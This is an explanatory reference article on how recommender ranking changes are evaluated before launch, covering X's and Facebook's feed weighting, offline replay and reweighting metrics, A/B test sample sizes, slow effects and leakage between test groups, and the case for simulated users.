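# Using simulated users to test recommender changes before launch

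## How ranking changes reach users and what can go wrong

A recommender chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as posts on Facebook, videos on YouTube, or hotels on a booking site. Platforms constantly make ranking changes, which are changes to how the recommender scores or orders items. Engineers may swap in a new prediction model, give it a new objective, or only adjust how much a comment counts relative to a like. Most ranking changes are small, but a few have changed what billions of people read. At least one company learned of some of the consequences only afterwards, from its own surveys and from complaints.

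To learn a change's effects before launch, platforms can test it on simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people using the recommender. Older simulated users follow equations or statistical models that researchers wrote or fitted. Newer ones, called synthetic users, use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model takes a written description of a person and simulates what that person would click, skip or answer.

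### How a feed gets its order

X has published much of its recommender's code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced what happens when someone opens the For You timeline. The system first gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. Filters drop anything older than 48 hours, anything the user has already seen, and posts flagged as unsafe. A machine-learning model then predicts, for each candidate, the probability of 15 kinds of response from this particular user: a like, a reply, a repost and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

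score = sum over responses of (weight of the response × predicted probability of the response)

The code then makes a few corrections to each post's score. By default, for instance, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. The posts appear roughly in order of corrected score, with advertisements mixed in.

The probabilities come from a model trained on past behavior, but people choose the weights and change them often. Twitter (now X) stored its weights separately from its code for that reason, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). In that year's weights, a reply counted as much as 27 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of a newer version of X's model, counts about sixty predictions, including the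 chance that the user will mute, block or report the author. Other platforms use different formulas, and YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time. But Narayanan argues in the same institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the large platforms' systems are far more alike than different.

A single weight can strongly affect how a feed ranks items. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feed has three candidates and counts only likes, at a weight of 1, and comments.

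| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, comment weight 4 | Score, comment weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Divisive political post | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Recipe video | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

At a comment weight of 4, the holiday photo ranks first and the political post second. At 10, the order reverses. The two posts tie at 7, where the photo's lead in likes (0.14) equals the political post's weighted lead in comments (0.02 × 7). The user hasn't changed, and nobody programmed the system to favor politics, but raising the comment weight promotes divisive posts because they attract comments.

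The effects can continue after the first day. Because the political post now sits at the top, more people see it and comment on it. The platform trains its next model on data that includes those comments, and that model may predict even more comments for similar posts. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations affect the behavior that later models learn from.

Some evidence of such a loop comes from X. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) describes a study that collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to fit their stated values, while posts the recommender amplified tended to clash with them. The clash showed up in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate influence on what the system showed next. The researchers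 observed feeds without altering any weights, so the loop is their explanation of the pattern, not an experimental result. X may have changed since. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has said that the platform cut recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude after the results came out.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) similarly reports that exposure to toxic content was 39.2% higher in X's For You feed than in its chronological Following feed, and exposure to polarizing content was 32.3% higher. People do not necessarily want the posts they respond to. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking had picked for them.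 Ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers.

### Facebook's 2018 reweighting

Facebook, which had billions of users, made a change much like the one in the table. In January 2018 its head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that ranking would prioritize posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". The company called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said the reason was users' well-being. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) revealed a second reason, found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

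The fullest account of the weights comes from a December 2017 company note that CNN obtained. Metz (2021) reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, an event RSVP 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. (Hagey and Horwitz give 30 for the RSVP but agree on the other figures.) The company then reduced the total for distant relationships, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. These points were for interactions that had taken place, but Narayanan, who pieced the system together from leaked documents and public descriptions, concludes that the feed applied the weights to predicted probabilities, as in the formula above. With a comment weight of 30, the invented political post would score 0.96 and the holiday photo 0.50.

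To choose these numbers, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and it examined experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company also ran three tests on a subset of users before launch. But the work took little more than a month, and the note does not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

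The change worked by the measures Facebook was watching. The fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in the summer of 2018 many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That November a staff researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. Data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 two researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new ranking.

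The memos are good evidence that angry material did well under the new weights and that publishers and parties noticed, but weaker evidence that the reweighting made citizens more hostile to each other, which none of the memos measured. The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone, and so did BuzzFeed, whose chief executive complained to the company after losing traffic. A Facebook spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the change added to them.

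Facebook was slow to make repairs. When staff proposed in 2020 to remove a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it materially reduced MSI, according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. Facebook did make that change for civic and health content. That year it also cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 and of "angry" reactions to zero, but left comments with by far the highest weight. Narayanan suspects that this adjustment also backfired, since divisive posts reliably attract comments, but no public document settles whether it did.

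### The path to launch

Platforms differ in the details, but a ranking change commonly passes through five stages, and real people meet it from the second one on.

Testing a ranking change starts with offline evaluation, in which engineers score the new version on logs of what the current recommender showed and how users responded. This requires few resources and doesn't expose users to the change, but the logs contain no reactions to items the current recommender never showed.

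The next step is an internal trial, in which employees use the new version in their own apps for a while. They catch crashes and absurd feeds, but there are few of them and they are hardly typical of the public.

The change then goes through an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares outcomes. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary noise must come from the change. The average difference the change causes in an outcome is its treatment effect. If, for illustration, users of the old version spend 30 minutes a day in the app and users of the new one spend 31, the estimated effect on time spent is one minute a day. Tests can also measure outcomes that aren't commercial. In an internal post, Facebook staff planning a ranking experiment listed inflammatory content and misinformation among the things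 to measure, along with MSI and the number of sessions. However, most tests are short, and they cannot easily detect effects that spread beyond the people in the test group.

If the numbers look good, the platform releases the change gradually, perhaps to 5% of users, then to half, then to everyone, and rolls it back if something breaks. Some platforms also keep a small group of users on the old version for months, called a long-term holdout, to detect slow effects, which sometimes reverse the initial result. Narayanan cites a long-running Facebook experiment in which sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

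Simulation would fit between the first stage and the second, after evaluation on the logs has ruled out the weakest versions and before any person has seen the rest. As in an A/B test, the procedure compares two conditions. The same population of simulated users browses once under the old weights and once under the new ones, and the difference in outcomes is a simulated treatment effect. Unlike a live test, a simulation can cover months of simulated time in an afternoon, and it can retrain the recommender on the users' clicks as it runs, so that a feedback loop can develop.

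In *Simulations in Recommender Systems*, Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini (2021) make the case for simulation from inside the travel site Booking.com. Live experiments are the gold standard there because they involve actual customers, but each can be expensive and only a few can run at once. Evaluation on logged data can handle many versions in parallel, but it works reasonably well only when the new version is close to the one that produced the logs. Simulation is more flexible because researchers can vary things that no live experiment controls, such as users' preferences or market conditions, and decide how much realism is worth building. Bernardi and colleagues see simulation as a complement to the other two methods and warn of a gap between simulation and reality. A simulated user reflects only what its designers built in or what a language model learned in training.

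### Three harms to look for

Crashes and falling revenue show up quickly in ordinary testing. This reference is concerned with three harms that may not.

Polarization here means partisan separation, which researchers measure in at least three ways: hostility to the other side, distance between opinions, and segregation of networks. These can change independently, so a claim about polarization needs to specify which measure it uses. One sign of growing hostility is a widening gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

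Use is compulsive when habit or weak self-control drives it beyond what the person would choose on reflection. Heavy use alone is not enough, since someone may watch three hours of chess videos a night and be glad of it. A better sign is that people keep overriding a daily time limit they set for themselves.

Manipulation is the hardest problem to identify. A recommender manipulates users when it achieves its objective by changing what they want or believe in ways they would not endorse. A system rewarded for clicks can get them by learning what a person likes or by shifting the person's tastes toward material that is easier to predict, and the click count looks the same either way. One sign of manipulation would be that, after some months with the recommender, people choose differently from a fixed menu of items and reject the change when they learn of it.

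The Facebook case suggests how hard it is to find these problems with simulated users before real people are exposed. A simulation run in December 2017 could probably have predicted that giving comments a weight of 30 would increase their number. To serve as a warning, it would also have had to predict that many of the comments would be angry, and that a political party's social media team in Poland would read the numbers and start writing different posts.

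## Why scores on logged data fail to predict live results

Most ranking changes go through offline evaluation first, and in academic research they seldom go further. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes it as the field's dominant method, partly because few academics have a live platform to experiment on. Companies use it to choose which versions to A/B test. If its scores reliably predicted live results, platforms would have much less use for simulated users. The scores come close to doing so in some online shops, but on at least one news site they ranked the worst recommender first.

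### Replaying a user's history

Offline evaluation is usually a replay. *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems* (Jeunen, 2019) describes how engineers hide some of each user's past interactions, train the recommender on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the hidden ones. Suppose someone watched eight videos and the engineers hide three of them, about chess, baking and cycling. The recommender then returns a list of five videos.

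| Position | Recommended video | Hidden item? | Credit at this position | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Juggling | No | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Chess | Yes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Football | No | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Baking | Yes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Gardening | No | 0.39 | 0 |

Recall@N is the share of the hidden items that appear among the first N recommendations. If three items are hidden and two of them appear in the first five recommendations, Recall@5 is 0.67, regardless of where in those five they appear.

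Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also takes the order into account:

DCG = sum over positions j of (relevance of the item at j) / log₂(1 + j)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible list

Relevance here is 1 for a hidden video and 0 for any other, though it can also be a rating. The list's total is 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. A perfect list would have the three hidden videos on top, for a total of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so nDCG is 1.06 / 2.13 = 0.50. Moving chess and baking to the first two places would raise it to 0.77. Engineers average these scores over all users and prefer the version with the higher average.

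A log records responses only to items that the old recommender showed or that people found for themselves, so a missing response can mean that the user wasn't interested or that the item never came up. If a new version recommends a juggling video and the log shows no response to it, the recommendation counts as a mistake, even though the user may never have seen the video and might have loved it. This problem, called exposure bias, favors new versions that recommend the same items as the old one. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because the missing responses aren't random.

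Measuring how much this matters requires knowing what users think of items they would normally never have seen. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) uses two datasets that come close to providing this. In the first, 1,411 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou saw, on average, 99.6% of 3,327 videos. In the second, 51 active users of the film site MovieLens said how much they wanted to watch films that several recommenders had suggested. The researchers trained about a hundred configurations of standard recommenders on ordinary, incomplete data from each service, then ranked the configurations by replay nDCG and again by the fuller data.

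Kendall's τ measures the agreement between the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. On MovieLens, the best replay design reached 0.43, which means it put roughly 70% of pairs of recommenders in the right order. When only the top ten recommendations counted and users had to be very interested, the best value was 0.29. On the Kuaishou data, every design gave a negative value, from −0.17 to −0.59, and at −0.59 replay puts about 80% of pairs in the wrong order.

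The reversal may have other causes besides exposure. Some of the recommenders are designed for ratings, but Parajuli and colleagues had to give them watch times instead. The Kuaishou data also lack a usable time order, so the test could not keep past data separate from future data. The fuller data are still not a live test, but replay did poorly at predicting the results a complete log would give, which is easier than predicting how people will behave under a new recommender.

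### Replay against live traffic

Replay also favors popular items, because it scores recommenders on how well they predict what people do, while the platform wants to know how much a recommendation changes what people do. A prediction that someone will read the day's biggest story is usually correct, but recommending it changes little, because the person would probably have found it anyway. Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, give this as the main reason why ranking recommenders by offline accuracy can produce the exact inverse of their ranking by click rate.

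*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on logged data and the worst with live readers. Recommenders that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the click rate by up to 35%, and visits became 2.5 times as long.

Maksai and colleagues then looked for offline scores that would have given better guidance. They had three weeks of the site's traffic, with about 227,000 clicks by readers who saw no recommendations and 168,000 by readers who did. Two other properties were about as useful as accuracy for predicting the click rate of the profiling recommender: how much the lists differed from reader to reader, and how many surprising but useful stories they contained. A formula combining these properties with accuracy improves on accuracy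 alone, but engineers have to fit it to live results from the same site, so they still need some live testing.

Beel, Genzmehr and colleagues (2013) compared research-paper recommenders in *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations* and found that offline and live results often contradicted each other. They suspect that satisfaction depends partly on human factors unrelated to an item's relevance. Such mismatches could also arise because the logs and the live test cover different people. Rossetti, Stella and Zanker (2016) ruled this out in *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* by using the same participants for both, and the offline and live rankings of algorithms still disagreed.

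Researchers have adjusted the scores to better predict live results. In *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation* (2023), Kasalický, Alves and Kordík propose a score that accounts for the order of events and removes the advantage of popular items. They say most recent papers still used methods that often fail to predict live performance.

### Reweighting the log

Statistics offers a more principled repair for exposure bias. If the old recommender chose items partly at random, and the platform recorded the probability of each choice, engineers can give more weight to responses to items that the new version would show more often. The method is called inverse propensity scoring:

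estimated value = average over impressions of (new probability / old probability) × reward

An impression is one instance of the recommender showing an item to a user. The two probabilities are the chances that the new and old versions would show that item to that user at that moment. The reward is whatever the platform counts, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the old version showed a video in 1% of 10,000 impressions, and those 100 impressions led to 5 clicks. The new version always shows this video. Each of the 100 impressions gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and the other 9,900 get a weight of zero because the new version would never show those items. The estimate is 5 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.05 clicks per impression. Over many logs, the estimates would average out to the true value, as long as people respond to the video as they did before.

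A single log gives a very noisy estimate, though, because only 100 of its 10,000 rows show the video. Each impression contributes 100 with a probability of 0.0005 and otherwise nothing, so its variance is about 100² × 0.0005 = 5. The standard error of the average is √(5 / 10,000), or about 0.022, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.006 to 0.094. Showing the video live 10,000 times would give a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.002, a tenth as large.

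Feeds make this much worse because they show ordered lists. There are 1,860,480 ways to pick and order five items from twenty candidates. If the old version had a one-in-ten chance of making the new version's choice at each of the five positions, it would show the new version's list once in 100,000 impressions. If the old version always sorts by score, it never shows any other list, so the log contains nothing to reweight.

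Engineers therefore cap the weights, which reduces the noise but adds bias. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) used one real test at the advertising company Criteo to look for a cap that would let them detect an improvement of 1%. Keeping the noise low enough required a cap below about 100, but guaranteeing a small enough bias required one above 10²³.

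Capping reduces the weight of exactly those items that the new version favors, so it tends to make new versions look worse than they are. A common remedy is to scale the whole estimate up to replace the lost weight, but this can go wrong too, as an invented example from Gilotte and colleagues shows. A tenth of a shop's customers have registered, and each is worth 10 under the old recommender. The rest are worth 1 each, so the average is 1.9. The new version raises registered customers to 12 and leaves the others alone, for a true average of 2.1. But because the new version treats registered customers so differently, capping removes 30% of their weight and none of anyone else's. The rescaled estimate is

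(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8

and a real improvement looks like a loss.

To solve this, they rescaled separately for different groups of impressions, or even for each context. They then compared four estimators with the click results of 39 past A/B tests, which covered hundreds of billions of recommendations.

| Estimator | Correlation with live effect | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
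|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Capped, rescaled overall | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Capped, rescaled by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Capped, rescaled by context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

With 39 tests the margins of error are wide (0.35 either way for the negative correlation), but the ordering makes sense. The best estimator is a useful filter because it misses few good ideas. Criteo's researchers consider missing a good idea the worse mistake, since nobody will test an idea that the filter rejects. But the estimator is a poor substitute for the live test, because 44% of the improvements it predicted were not improvements. Criteo also had favorable conditions, since its recommender already randomized its choices and recorded their probabilities, and the reward arrived within moments.

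### What reweighting leaves out

Inverse propensity scoring reweights the recorded responses, but they still come from people who were using the old recommender. In the example above, 5% of people clicked on a video that came up once in a hundred impressions. Under the new version, they would see it every time. They might be sick of it by the third day, or they might develop a taste for that kind of video, but the log contains no record of either reaction.

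The estimate also misses the new version's effect on later visits, for the same reason. The formula holds fixed who came to the platform, how often, and in what mood. If the new version drives people away, the estimate won't fall, because the log still contains all the visits they made under the old version.

In principle, engineers could reweight whole histories by multiplying the ratios of successive impressions. But if each ratio were 100, a history of ten impressions would have a weight of 10²⁰, and the old version would produce such a history once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is more than any platform has logged.

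Statistical models that predict responses have a similar weakness if engineers train them only on old logs. New versions of a recommender change how people use the service, so these models often can't predict what people will do. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at YouTube Music.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to show how large the omission can be. In one setting, the simulated users grow fonder of topics they see often. A recommender that showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings had almost the same offline nDCG as one that picked at random. Once running, it earned much higher ratings than the random one because it had changed users' tastes. Average liking started near 3 on a five-point scale for every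 topic, and by the end it was above 4.5 for two of them. When tastes were held fixed, the advantage over random picks disappeared.

### Where offline scores do predict live ones

The same study also provides some of the better evidence for offline scores. Krauth and colleagues ran eleven recommenders in six simulated settings. In all six, recommenders with better nDCG, or with smaller errors in predicting ratings, tended to earn higher average ratings once they were running, although further increases in nDCG brought little improvement near the top. But the researchers drew their starting data uniformly at random from all pairs of users and items, which removes exposure bias. Their result suggests that replay works reasonably well on a fair sample of responses, which ordinary logs do not provide.

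*How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models in Amazon's product search. Each shopper saw one list that merged the results of two models, and the researchers counted the units shoppers bought. The live difference was statistically significant for 101 pairs. The best offline scores, including nDCG, correctly predicted the winner in 97% of those pairs. Scores that used a product's estimated probability of purchase instead of actual purchases did so in 66% to 78%.

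Offline scores predicted live results much better here than at swissinfo.ch, partly because shoppers who search have already typed what they want, which leaves less for the ranking to change. The offline scores and the live test also both counted purchases, and the replayed queries were recent. Most importantly, shoppers buy within minutes of searching, so it didn't matter that a log can't show what people do the next month.

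Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, found a similar link in recommendations at the German online shop OTTO. They built one model with an adjustable setting that shifts it between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they tested five values of that setting, each on a different random group of users, with about 26.5 million impressions in total. A 1% higher Recall@20 was associated with about 0.9% more clicks per impression but about 0.2% fewer purchases per click, so whether a higher score is desirable depends on which of these the shop wants to increase. The study compares only five versions of one model, so it provides little evidence about whether offline scores can rank different models.

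The studies of 2013 to 2016 gave reason to distrust offline scores in general. Newer work at Amazon and OTTO suggests that a score can predict a live result when it measures nearly the same thing as the live test and the response comes quickly. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025) similarly finds reweighted logs reliable only when the outcome of interest matches the behavior in the log, and it proposes synthetic users as an extra filter between offline evaluation and live tests. Such a match may not be enough, since replay in the 2026 Kuaishou comparison got the order wrong even for watching videos, the behavior it had recorded.

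Logged data usually doesn't measure the harms at issue here. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), a paper on synthetic users, cites a 2019 survey by Dietmar Jannach and Michael Jugovac to support the claim that offline evaluation cannot measure engagement or satisfaction. Polarization, compulsive use and manipulation are even harder to measure from logs. A log can show that someone watched for three hours but not whether they had meant to stop after one, and reweighting the data cannot supply an outcome that the platform never recorded. Facebook, for example, learned of its users' complaints about the 2018 feed by asking them.

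## What live A/B tests measure and which harms they miss

A live A/B test shows how real people react to the new version, which a log cannot show. But most tests are short and track a limited set of metrics, so they can miss harms that build slowly or affect something the platform doesn't measure. They can also miss harms that spread to the comparison group.

### Why random assignment works

Each user in a test has two possible outcomes, such as the minutes they would spend in the app under the old version and under the new one. The difference is the effect of the change on that user. Nobody can observe it, because each user gets only one version, but a test can estimate the average:

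treatment effect = average outcome if everyone had the new version − average outcome if everyone had the old version

A live A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so if the groups are large, they have nearly the same mix of ages, habits and moods, including traits nobody has recorded. Each group's average is then a fair estimate of how the whole population would behave under that version. If people could choose the new feed instead, the platform's heaviest users might sign up first, and they would spend more time in the app whichever version they had.

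The argument assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users get. Recommenders often violate this assumption.

### The cost in traffic

People differ so much from one another that small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple rule for the number of users needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups:

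n = 16 × variance / effect²

The effect is the smallest difference the platform wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Analysts usually count a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% when the change does nothing. They also want an 80% chance of passing that threshold when the effect is real, so the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 from zero. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n users is √(2 × variance / n). Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.68 × variance / effect², which Kohavi and colleagues round up.

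For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p). Here are two invented cases.

| | Clicks | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under the old version | 5% | 0.1% (1 user in 1,000) |
| Relative change to detect | 1% | 5% |
| Absolute change | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Variance | 0.0475 | 0.000999 |
| Users needed per arm | 3.04 million | 6.39 million |

The test for harm needs twice as many users, even though the relative change is five times as large. Among 6.39 million people, the old version would harm about 6,390 and the new one about 6,710, a difference of 320 cases that is just large enough to distinguish from random variation. With 300,000 users per arm, the test would detect the increase only about 9% of the time. If the platform took the lack of a significant result as proof of safety and launched to a billion users, the new version would harm 50,000 more people than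 the old one.

Many real tests are noisy too. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) examined 67 marketing tests from a large online shop and estimated that two runs of the same test would agree on the direction of the effect only 69% of the time.

Even large platforms run short of traffic for A/B tests. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, more than 58 teams ran 520 tests in a year on the app's mobile home screen alone, and the company still struggles to test all its ideas.

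### How often tested ideas succeed

Most of this traffic goes to testing ideas that don't work. Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates, some more than a decade old, from several companies. They then calculated what share of apparent successes would be false alarms in tests with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Company or product | Ideas that succeed | Apparent successes that are false |
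|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The last column's figure for a 10% success rate can be derived from 1,000 ideas. The tests detect 80 of the 100 good ones. Of the 900 that do nothing, 2.5% (about 22) look like improvements by chance. So roughly 22 of the 102 apparent successes are false.

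More recent figures are similar. In the two divisions that run about 80% of Spotify's experiments, around 12% of experiments find an improvement worth launching, although 64% give a usable answer, which may be that the change does nothing or makes things worse. At Microsoft, about a third of tested ideas improved their target metrics, a third made no significant difference, and a third made them worse (Kohavi and Dmitriev, 2016). Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* reports that teams roll back 42% of experiments, but this includes tests in which the target metric only failed to improve.

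These rates are a good argument for adding a check that uses fewer resources before the live test. If nine ideas in ten fail, even a mediocre filter could save a lot of traffic, as long as it didn't reject the few good ones.

### Effects that take months

The best-documented slow effect is what Google's researchers call ads blindness. People who see many poor ads on Google's search page gradually become less willing to click on any ads. A short test of a version with more ads would record the extra clicks but miss most of the later decline.

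Running a test for longer isn't enough to measure slow changes in user behavior, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Seasons and system updates change the immediate effect of the new version, often by more than the slow change. The researchers therefore gave both groups the same version after the test ended. Any remaining difference in behavior had to come from what the groups had experienced during the test.

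That design gives no result until the end, so they added a second group that also received the new version. Each day they filled this group with different people, drawn at random from users who normally had the old version. This group and the long-term group saw the same version each day but had different histories, so comparing them showed changes in users' behavior as they happened.

Across ten changes to Google's ads system, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along roughly exponential curves. Suppose clicks per ad will eventually fall by 10%, with a time constant of 60 days. A two-week test would measure a drop of 2.1%, and a three-month test 7.8%. Google responded to its findings by cutting the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

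Since each study took about three months, the researchers also looked for surrogates, which are short-term measures that predict a long-term outcome. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the slow change to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they link to. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome as well for the next change as it did for earlier ones. Google's models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Developing a surrogate for polarization would likewise require a set of long experiments that had measured polarization itself.

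Long-term holdouts avoid this problem by measuring the eventual outcome directly. Facebook has kept a group of users out of all its tested changes to measure their combined effect over time. Collis used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a nine-year study of advertising. A holdout can reveal habits that keep building after an ordinary test ends, but by then everyone else has been using the new version for months or years.

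### When the groups affect each other

A recommender learns from its users, but most companies do not train each version in an A/B test only on its own users. *BAFF* (2026), a paper on online advertising, describes the standard practice as training both versions on the combined log, so each version also learns from people who use the other.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a live test that randomly assigned whole countries to the old or new version of a recommender. The new version promoted recently published items. Viewing of recent items also rose in countries that still had the old version, and it rose most where people's tastes overlapped with those in countries with the new version. This is only a correlation across countries, but it is what one would expect if the old version had learned from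 the new version's data.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that such leakage can reverse a test's result for simple recommenders that learn by trial and error. In an invented example, the old version always shows the video with the best click rate so far, and it has settled on one that gets 4%. The new version uses a tenth of its impressions to try other videos, which get 3% on average, and finds one that gets 6%.

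| | Click rate, old version | Click rate, new version | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version learns only from its own users | 4.0% | 5.7% | +1.7 points |
| Both versions learn from the combined log | 6.0% | 5.7% | −0.3 points |

With shared data, the old version can recommend the better video that the new version found, without doing the searching itself. The platform would keep the old version and then lose the benefit of the new one's discoveries. Li and colleagues suggest watching overall performance as the platform shifts traffic toward the apparent winner, because a drop probably means that the wrong version won the test.

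Leakage can also hide an effect that depends on wide use. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports that a new thumbnail format on the gaming platform Roblox made no significant difference in tests but improved results after launch. Zheng and Zhao suspect that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format and that the recommender then learned to promote the ones that worked. They give few details of the post-launch comparison, so other causes are possible.

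The same mechanism could hide a harm. The Polish party whose posts turned more negative after Facebook's 2018 reweighting would have had little reason to change its tone for a test on a few percent of users. If it had changed its tone anyway, people in both arms could have seen the more negative posts, so comparing the arms would have shown only part of the effect. Long-term holdouts have the same weakness.

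Cluster randomization reduces the leakage by assigning whole groups of connected or similar users to the same version. It works only to the extent that the clusters are separate, and the test across countries suggests that even national borders are leaky. It also needs more people, because users in the same cluster tend to behave alike and each adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

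1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of users per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With invented values of 1,000 and 0.01, the factor is about 11, and the click test above would need 33 million users per arm.

Another option is to give each arm its own users and its own content. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this separation at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, without changing the recommender. They held the share of viewers at 10% and cut the share of creators whose content those viewers could see from 70% to 10%. Time spent on new and unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. In a smaller test, with 2% of viewers and creators, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests of this kind usually concern the content that was most affected.

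### Harms outside the metrics

An A/B test covers only the outcomes that someone chose to measure. Spotify's *42 percent rolled back* gives the example of a change that lowers a metric nobody is watching by 0.2%, and warns that many such losses add up. Spotify therefore requires guardrail metrics, which a change should not worsen even if it improves its target metric. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a decision rule that combines tests for improvement, for deterioration, and for whether any loss stays within an acceptable margin.

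Platforms can also stop a test or rollout automatically when a guardrail metric gets worse, but each additional metric increases the chance of a false alarm. Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* calculates that ten metrics at a 5% threshold will produce about one false alarm every two rollouts, and it suggests a stricter threshold, such as 1%, for automatic stops. However, in the rare-harm example above, with 6.39 million users per arm, a 1% threshold would lower the chance of detecting the harm from 80% to about 60%.

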